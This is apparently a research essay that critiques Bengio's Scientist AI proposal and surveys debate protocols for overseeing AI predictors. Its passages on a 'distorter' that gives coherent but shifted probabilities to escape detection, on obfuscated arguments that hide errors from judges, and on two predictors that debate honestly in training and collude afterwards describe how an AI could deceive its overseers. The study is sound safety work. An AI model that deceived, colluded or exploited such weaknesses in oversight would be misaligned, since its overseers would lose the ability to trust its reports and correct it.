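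The theory of logical induction addresses part of this problem, but Bengio and colleagues do not discuss it. They cite *Embedded Agency*, by Demski and Garrabrant, on the difficulty that a predictor is part of the world it models, but they do not cite *Logical Induction*. The omission matters because their posterior can be exactly 0 or 1 for anything that follows from the data, including the output of a program. A Predictor that has not calculated the 87,653rd digit of π should report a probability of 0.10 that it is 7, but the loss counts this as a departure from the posterior, just as it would count a lie. Logical induction defines what an honest reasoner with limited time should report. It is not a ready replacement, because its guarantees set no limit on how long they take to hold, and a logical inductor needs more computing power than the traders it resists.

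### Paraphrases, entailments and shared mechanisms

Bengio and colleagues expect the links between statements to make steering difficult. Suppose a Predictor has learned to treat "the dam is sound" as meaning "an engineer would call the dam sound". This hidden meaning explains inspection reports well, but it is worse at explaining seepage measurements and leaks at dams that engineers had approved. The Predictor's answers would also have to be consistent across paraphrases and translations of the statement, its implications, such as "the core is not eroding", and statements that contradict it. Bengio and colleagues argue that a hidden meaning takes extra description, which a prior that favours simple models penalises unless the hidden meaning explains the records better by enough to offset the penalty.

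The Explainer adds a similar constraint. If it explains a low leak probability with the statements that the foundation is dry and the spillway is clear, the Predictor has to assign a probability to each statement, and the final answer depends on these probabilities. A false conclusion therefore requires a false probability at some step or a violation of the rules for combining probabilities.

Every future event in the model must also share its causal mechanism with some past event, so a Predictor can't use one theory of erosion to explain the leaks in its records and a more comforting one to predict leaks next year.

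These constraints would make it hard to lie about one statement at a time, but they do much less to rule out the shifted distribution from the dam example, in which the probability of a leak falls from 0.30 to 0.10 and every other answer changes to match. An honest Bayesian would report the same distribution after starting from a prior whose odds of a leak were about a quarter as high. Because it is a genuine posterior, it gives paraphrases equal probabilities and respects every entailment and contradiction.

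The records also provide little evidence against the distorted predictor. If the two Bayesians predict the entire dataset one record at a time, the distorted one's total logarithmic penalty is at most 0.25 higher than the honest one's, however many records there are. The two differ only in their choice of prior. Training would have to enforce that choice precisely enough to distinguish 0.10 from 0.30, which requires a good approximation to the posterior that nobody can compute exactly.

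Shared mechanisms help if the distortion is about dams in general, because a false theory of erosion would make bad predictions about thousands of past dams. They help much less if the distortion is about a hidden crack in one dam.

### One false assumption, thousands of errors

The same example shows a weakness in the counting argument. The chatbot calculation treats the 10,000 errors as independent, but a single false assumption could produce all of them. Suppose one in a million Predictors within some loss band assumes that a user who stops mentioning symptoms is recovering. If this assumption leads it to approve every harmful reply, the dangerous fraction is at least one in a million, however many replies there are. The exponent should be the number of independent causes of the errors, which may be as low as one.

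Bengio and colleagues partly allow for this. In their appendix, they count the "effective number of independent harm-relevant deviations", which would be close to 1 in this case, so the exponent in the chatbot example would no longer be huge.

The guardrail compares the chance of harm if the system releases an answer with the chance if it does not. A Predictor that makes the fairly ordinary assumption that its answers have no effect on the world gives the same probability in both cases, so the guardrail releases everything. An untrained network that answers about 0.5 to every question does the same, though its answers are too uninformative to help anyone cause much harm. A partly trained Predictor could be more dangerous if it had learned a lot of chemistry but not yet that its answers affect the world.

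The loss might correct this error slowly. Suppose the honest estimates of harm are 0.002 if the system releases the answer and 0.001 if it does not. Reporting 0.001 in both cases hides the fact that releasing the answer doubles the risk, but it adds only about 0.0004 to the logarithmic loss on the first question.

The paper gives two replies to objections of this kind. The first is that a Predictor with a false assumption still departs from the posterior, so the objective penalises it whatever the source of the error. The paper mentions a Predictor that gives too much weight to the theory that a hidden malicious agent explains its data, and treats its errors like any others. This reply is right about the ideal objective, but as the examples show, the penalty can be very small, and a practical objective may not detect the error at all.

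Their second reply is that their rarity claim applies within each loss band. A false assumption with broad effects would raise the loss and move the Predictor to a higher band, where it would have to be rare among equally inaccurate Predictors. A Predictor whose false assumption has narrow effects could stay in a low band, but only a few of the many possible narrow errors would support the same harmful plan.

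This reply shows that the objection does not refute the theorem, but it gives no figure for R_shell. Short, general rules can be common among neural networks even if the behaviour they produce would be extremely unlikely were each answer chosen separately. Bengio and colleagues concede that nobody has formally shown R_shell to be small for any specific scenario. They also acknowledge that their geometric bound can fail if harmful errors lie along directions in which the loss hardly changes. In the example with 10,000 coordinates, if 10 percent of the squared error typically fell on the 100 harmful ones, a pattern that had a probability below 10⁻³¹³ would become normal.

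### Whether training favours dangerous Predictors

Even if dangerous Predictors are rare among random networks, training could still produce one, because it does not choose networks at random. Gyges's *Counting Arguments and AI* compares arguments from rarity to the creationist claim that proteins could not have evolved because so few arrangements of amino acids work. That claim fails because evolution does not pick arrangements at random either.

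Bengio and colleagues reasonably answer that evolution rewards working proteins, while consequence-invariant training never rewards harm. A Go program finds rare winning moves because training rewards it for winning. Without a reward for harm, training could favour dangerous Predictors only if they happened to share some other property that it rewards.

But there may be such a property. *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* argues that the model that best predicts the data is likely to pursue goals, because goal-directed reasoning is more general than a collection of separate rules. If so, C_bad could be very large, even though no one rewarded the Predictor for causing harm. A weaker version of this worry applies even if the Predictor has no goals. Coordinated harm requires systematic errors, and a trained network's errors are probably much more systematic than those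 of a random network with the same loss, because training favours rules that apply to many questions at once.

Some people also use counting arguments to reach the opposite conclusion, that training will probably produce deceptive systems. *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* holds that those arguments provide almost no evidence about how standard training will turn out. The same caution seems to apply when a counting argument supports safety. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* raises broader practical and theoretical doubts about the proposal. Introducing an interview with Bengio recorded in April 2026, Wiblin notes that critics question how solid the approach would be in practice.

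### Knowledge the Predictor does not report

A trained network may also contain information that its answers do not reveal. Getting a system to report such information is known as *eliciting latent knowledge*, a problem that Bengio and colleagues claim to solve only partially. Users can ask about anything that language can express, and the Explainer has to put its reasons into words, but the network could still rely on internal representations that no statement captures.

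In a 2025 talk, Bengio accepts this gap and claims a one-sided guarantee. With enough data and computing power, users can trust the Predictor when it is highly confident, though it may fail to report something it has worked out. Formally, a failure occurs when, for some margin ρ, the Predictor reports a probability below ρ/2 while the posterior is above ρ, or makes the matching error near 1. If ρ is 0.1, reporting 0.04 when the posterior is 0.2 is a failure. As training continues, the share of users' questions that produce such failures should shrink to zero.

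Most questions about harm have no certain answer, so Bengio suggests asking about the posterior probability of harm. For example, it may be uncertain whether a dam will leak, but the statement "the posterior probability of a leak is between 0.25 and 0.35" is either true or false, and the Predictor should learn which with enough computing power.

The claim that a Predictor can withhold knowledge but not lie resembles the result for a logical inductor on settled questions, and it has similar gaps. It holds only in the limit, and it assumes that the Predictor converges to the posterior on the questions users ask. It also concerns the share of questions with confident errors, so a confident error about an important dam could remain if users rarely ask about that dam.

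### Looking for dangerous Predictors

Bengio and colleagues suggest testing their claims by training many Predictors from different random starting points, grouping them into bands by loss, and searching each band for dangerous ones. Finding many in one band would refute the claim that R_shell is small. Researchers could also check whether gradients or other information used in training predict which Predictors are dangerous. If they do, that would be evidence of a large C_bad.

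However, Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that finding no dangerous Predictors would not prove that R_shell is small. If 3,000 independent training runs produced none, a researcher could be about 95 percent confident that the rate was below one in a thousand. Any claim of a much smaller rate, let alone 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰, would have to rest on the structural argument. Random starting networks do little to help estimate R_shell for the low-loss bands, since almost none would have a low loss. Bengio and colleagues point to sampling methods from statistical physics that might reach these bands.

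The search also requires a way to recognise a dangerous Predictor. The definition compares outcomes under the exact posterior, so researchers would need a substitute, such as a small artificial world in which they can calculate every probability. A dangerous Predictor could go unnoticed if its answers were coherent and the only false ones were about questions that are never settled.

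## Debate: a weak tester helped by a second predictor

A tester that can't find a coherent distorter's false answers could ask a second capable predictor to look for them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in 2018 and called it *debate*. Two AI systems defend opposing answers before a weaker judge, who decides which answer is right. Here the judge is the tester, and one of the systems may be a distorter.

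### Narrowing a claim to one step

Suppose the chance that a dam leaks depends on ten yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the decade is wet and whether the core has eroded. These give 1,024 scenarios, and the probability of a leak is the sum of one entry per scenario. An honest predictor would give a total of 0.30. The distorter states one entry as 0.01 instead of 0.21, so its total is 0.10. The tester needs an hour with an engineer to check one entry, so checking them all would take about six months of full-time work.

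With a second predictor, the tester can proceed as follows:

1. The distorter states a subtotal for each half of the list, such as 0.06 and 0.04. The tester checks that they add up to 0.10.
2. The second predictor, which has worked out the sum for itself, names a half with a false subtotal.
3. They repeat this with the named half. After ten rounds one entry is left, and the tester takes it to the engineer.

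The tester has done ten additions and spent one hour with the engineer. The distorter can move the error by changing its subtotals, but in every round the subtotal for at least one of the two halves must be false. Doubling the list adds only one round.

The saving depends on how well the second predictor can identify the half that contains the false entry. If it picked halves at random, it would reach the false entry in only one debate out of 1,024.

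### Doubly-efficient debate

The original theory of debate assumed that both debaters had unlimited computing power. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) consider an honest debater with limited time, and prove that the halving method works for any computation the debaters can write out step by step. If the computation takes T steps, the honest debater needs time proportional to T log T, which is little more than running the computation once. With that much time, it wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgments doesn't grow with T.

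A second version uses *cross-examination*. The distorter writes out the whole computation, the second predictor names one faulty step, and the tester reads only that step. The tester and the debaters may also question separate copies of each debater that can't communicate. This makes it harder for the distorter to change its account to suit the question.

Human judgments vary, so another version has the distorter state a probability for each step, such as a 75 percent chance that an engineer would call a certain crack dangerous. If the second predictor objects, the tester asks many engineers and compares their answers with the stated probability. This works only if small errors in the steps don't build up into a large error in the final answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a computation *K-Lipschitz* if changing the probability of every judgment by at most δ changes the probability of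 the final answer by less than K × δ.

The number of judgments then grows with K² but not with the length of the computation. Even so, with the paper's settings, which were presumably chosen to simplify the proof, K = 1 already requires about 20 million samples of the disputed step. K is also large for long chains. If a conclusion requires that 1,000 independent judgments all come out positive, lowering the probability of each from 1 to 0.999 lowers the probability of the conclusion from 1 to 0.37, so K is at least 632.

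The main restriction is that the debater has to write out the full argument in steps a human could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that such an argument can be far too long to write even if the AI's computation is short. In that case, the debaters have to explore the argument without writing all of it down.

### Obfuscated arguments

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on experiments in which people debated physics questions in front of human judges. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument containing a fatal error that neither side could locate. They call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

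Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. Fast tests show that the number isn't prime, but factoring it is impractical. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime because it has no factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that one of these claims must be false, but can't say which without making progress on factoring the number. If the debaters keep splitting the range, the judge will almost certainly end up checking a small range that contains no factor, so the dishonest debater wins.

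Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge, who could learn that factoring is hard. They worry more about ordinary arguments. To build one, the dishonest debater picks a relevant subclaim that is probably true if its answer is right and about 50 percent likely to be true if the answer is wrong. It asserts the subclaim, uses it to support the answer, and repeats. Soon its argument rests on several false assumptions, and even the debater doesn't know which they are.

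Honest arguments can look the same to the judge. In one honest argument that Barnes and Christiano mapped out, the largest disagreement at the final steps was between about 100 percent and 96 percent. The judge in that argument often had to be at least 99 percent sure of a step to favour the honest side.

A distorter can use such an argument without giving any incoherent answers. Suppose a dam is safe only if 1,000 statements are all true, and both predictors give each statement a probability of 0.999. The probability that the dam is safe is 0 if exactly one statement is false and nobody knows which, about 0.37 if the errors are independent, and 0.999 if the statements are either all true or all false. Any answer from 0 to 0.999 is coherent with the answers about single statements. The distorter can report 0.999 and the honest predictor 0, and the tester can't make a Dutch book against either.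 If exactly one statement is false, checking ten at random would find it only 1 percent of the time.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a protocol in which the honest side doesn't have to locate the error. Alice, the *prover*, answers the question and splits her argument into subclaims. Bob, the *estimator*, assigns probabilities to the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true together. Alice then chooses a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. They repeat this process on that subclaim, and after d rounds a human judges the last one.

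In effect, Bob sets prices and Alice bets against them. In the earlier tests, the suspect predictor set the prices, but here Alice is the suspect, and she has to profit from her bets to show that Bob's doubts are mistaken.

Before the first round, Bob gives a probability for the original claim. A random draw from that probability decides whether Alice gets a small reward for her answer. Each later bet settles against the probabilities Bob gives in the next round, except the last, which settles against the human's judgment. Bob loses whatever Alice gains.

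Now suppose Alice falsely claims that a hard-to-factor number is prime. She divides the possible factors up to its square root into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Exactly one of these subclaims is false, but neither debater can tell which. Bob runs a fast primality test, so he gives her original claim a probability of 0, and she gets no initial reward. He gives each subclaim a probability of 0.9 and says that exactly one is false. If Alice bets that one of them is more likely than that, she gains nothing on average, even though the human who checks the last range will probably find no factor in it.

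The general proof uses outcome indistinguishability. For any fixed strategy of Alice's, some Bob gives probabilities that she can't tell from the truth, on average over the questions, so her bets earn almost nothing. The proof constructs this Bob by repeated corrections, much as Dwork and colleagues construct a predictor that passes their tests. However, Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that nobody could run this construction, because each correction uses the true answers. The proof shows only that a suitable Bob of limited size exists, and training still has to find him.

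If Alice makes q subclaims per round, the bound on Bob's size is proportional to

q × 8^q × n × d² / η²,

where n is the length of the question and η is the extra gain that Bob allows Alice. Each unit of size may include one run of Alice's own program. The factor 8^q is about 134 million for nine subclaims and more than 10⁸⁹ for 99, so the protocol is practical only if Alice makes a few subclaims at a time.

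### Which honest arguments survive

Bob's method also works against some honest arguments. If Alice's conclusion depends on 100 subclaims, all true, a dishonest Bob can assign each a probability of 0.99 and say that exactly one is false. Alice knows they are all true, but she can earn only 0.01 by betting on any one.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require Alice's argument to be *ρ-stable*. Suppose someone replaces the correct answers to the subclaims with random ones, each of which is wrong with probability at most ε. The argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε, the conclusion then changes with probability at most ρ × ε. (An earlier version of the paper defined stability differently, which made its main theorem wrong. The version of July 2026 corrects this.)

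For example, suppose a dam counts as safe if most of its 99 seepage sensors give normal readings, and 66 of them do. At least 17 of those 66 readings would have to be wrong to overturn the conclusion that the dam is safe, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. If only 50 readings are normal, one error is enough, and ρ is 50. If the conclusion needs all 99 readings to be normal, ρ is 99.

When Bob wrongly doubts a conclusion, stability limits how small his errors on the subclaims can be. With ρ = 4, if he is completely wrong about the conclusion and his answers stay consistent, he must be off by at least 1/4 on some subclaim, then by at least 1/16 in the next round. The stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round to make up for the shrinking error. After three rounds of splitting, Bob has gained 1/256 from denying Alice her initial reward but loses 1/64 on the last bet.

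If Alice's only arguments are unstable, she loses even when she is right. The protocol rejects some true claims to avoid accepting false ones. This is a problem for mathematical proofs, since one bad step can invalidate them, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having software check those separately.

The guarantee also applies only on average. If training reaches the equilibrium they describe, Alice answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly, where ε is a tolerance that also limits how often her arguments may be unstable. If ε is 0.01, she might get nearly 5 percent wrong.

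The theorem sets η to ε/ρ^(d+1), so a smaller ε makes Bob larger, and the bound on his size grows as ρ^(2d). The full argument has q^d final steps, so for deep arguments the bound improves on checking everything only if ρ² is less than q. With nine sensors, this condition holds when seven readings are normal (ρ is 7/3) but not when six are (ρ is 3).

### Checking stable arguments at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a newer protocol with a guarantee for each question. Alice states an answer to every subclaim. Bob first checks whether her argument is too sensitive to errors. If it is, she loses. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with weights calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues with that subclaim. If Alice's original answer is false, each debate catches her with probability at least 1/ρ^d.

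If most of the 99 readings are abnormal, at least 17 of Alice's 66 claims that a reading is normal are false, so picking one at random finds a false claim at least 26 percent of the time. If each reading rests on a similar argument with 99 parts, and each of those parts on another, a debate that picks at random at each level reaches a false final step about 1.7 percent of the time. About 267 debates would catch the lie 99 percent of the time, whereas checking the full argument would mean checking 970,299 final steps.

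Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can learn about human judgments only by asking for them. In this example, reaching the right verdict 99 percent of the time takes at least 58 judgments. This bound counts the judgments made by both the tester and an honest Bob, so it doesn't contradict the long-sum example, where the second predictor had worked out all 1,024 entries beforehand. Debate lets the tester draw on the second predictor's budget, but if the two budgets together are too small to find the error, the tester is no better off. Barnes and Christiano reached a similar conclusion about debaters with limited computing power.

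In this protocol, Bob doesn't need to know which subclaims are false, so an ordinary program could do his job. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) removes the second debater altogether. Debate assumes two equally able systems, one of them truthful, and the paper argues that both assumptions may be unrealistic. In one of its protocols, a tester questions a single system. If a conclusion still holds when a fraction ε of the human judgments behind it are wrong, the tester needs a number of judgments proportional to 1/ε. This protocol is secure only against cheating systems that run in polynomial time.

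A second predictor seems most valuable for arguments that depend on every step, because random checks are too weak there. But in those same arguments, a distorter can hide an error that the second predictor can't find.

### Experiments with people and language models

Most experiments test whether debate improves a judge's accuracy, which is easier to measure than resistance to a distorter. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, reviews earlier experiments, whose results were mixed. Debate helped when the debaters were skilled humans but not when they were GPT-4. When the debaters had no information that the judge lacked, debate was not significantly better than asking the weak judge without a debate.

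Results from 2026 are also mixed. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports a benefit in domains with verifiable answers. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes five experiments with 507 people and more than 40 with language models, on questions about scientific and technological discoveries. Debate helped the human judges. Among the AI judges in one condition, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.85 to 90.40 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.26 to 78.95 percent, though the drop was not statistically significant at the 5 percent level. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) uses detective stories in which two models accuse different suspects from the same evidence, and argues that judges' biases undermine debate.

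Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to play prover-estimator debate on reading-comprehension questions. In the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60 percent without a clear upward trend, and the prover hardly changed its behaviour. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the original claim, and the estimator gave nearly every claim a probability close to 50 percent.

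Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what training can teach, not just the size of the models. They may be right, but results from models this small are weak evidence about frontier systems, and the debates were shallow. They also didn't test obfuscated arguments, so their work doesn't test the protocol's main purpose.

### Ability, incentives and collusion

How capable the second system must be depends on the protocol:

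| Protocol | Task of the second system | Computing power it needs | Human judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubly-efficient debate | Find a false step | About as much as the whole computation | A number that doesn't grow with the computation's length |
| Prover-estimator debate | Give probabilities that the prover can't profit from | More than the prover, by a factor that grows as 8^q | One per debate, over at least about ρ^d debates |
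| Li and colleagues' protocol | Pick subclaims at random with the right weights | Little, for simple rules such as a majority | One per debate, over about ρ^d debates |

The second system also has to gain from exposing errors, and whether it does depends on the scoring rule. Barnes and Christiano consider a statement whose honest probability is 98 percent. If a distorter says 99.99 percent and the judge awards the win to whoever was closer to the outcome, the distorter beats an honest debater 98 percent of the time. Barnes and Christiano instead score each debater by the probability it gave to what turned out to be true, which makes the honest answer the best one on average.

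Even a well-rewarded second predictor won't object to an error that it shares, and the two predictors are likely to share errors if they learned from the same data. The human judge may share them too. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists good human input and a solution to obfuscated arguments among the things that debate still needs.

Collusion is a more serious problem. In the long sum, a colluding second predictor could name a half whose subtotal is true, and the engineer would end up confirming a true entry. When doubly-efficient debate is used after training, no human takes part. Users trust the first system's answer unless the second objects, so a colluding second system only has to stay silent. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a study of language models that check one another's answers, acknowledges that a colluding pair could defeat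 its method or even invert the signal.

These debates are zero-sum, so a debater that loses on purpose during training gets a lower reward, and training should discourage this. But the proofs assume that each debater cares only about its payoff. Two copies of one distorter might both care more about whether the owner repairs the dam, and could then debate honestly in training and collude afterwards.

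For stable arguments, the tester can avoid this risk by running Bob's part of Li and colleagues' protocol itself, using random numbers that Alice can't predict. For other arguments, it can plant errors and check whether the second predictor reports them. If the second predictor fails to report 10 percent of errors, planting 44 will expose it about 99 percent of the time. But a predictor that doesn't report errors about one particular dam, and reports all others, would pass if the planted errors were about other dams.
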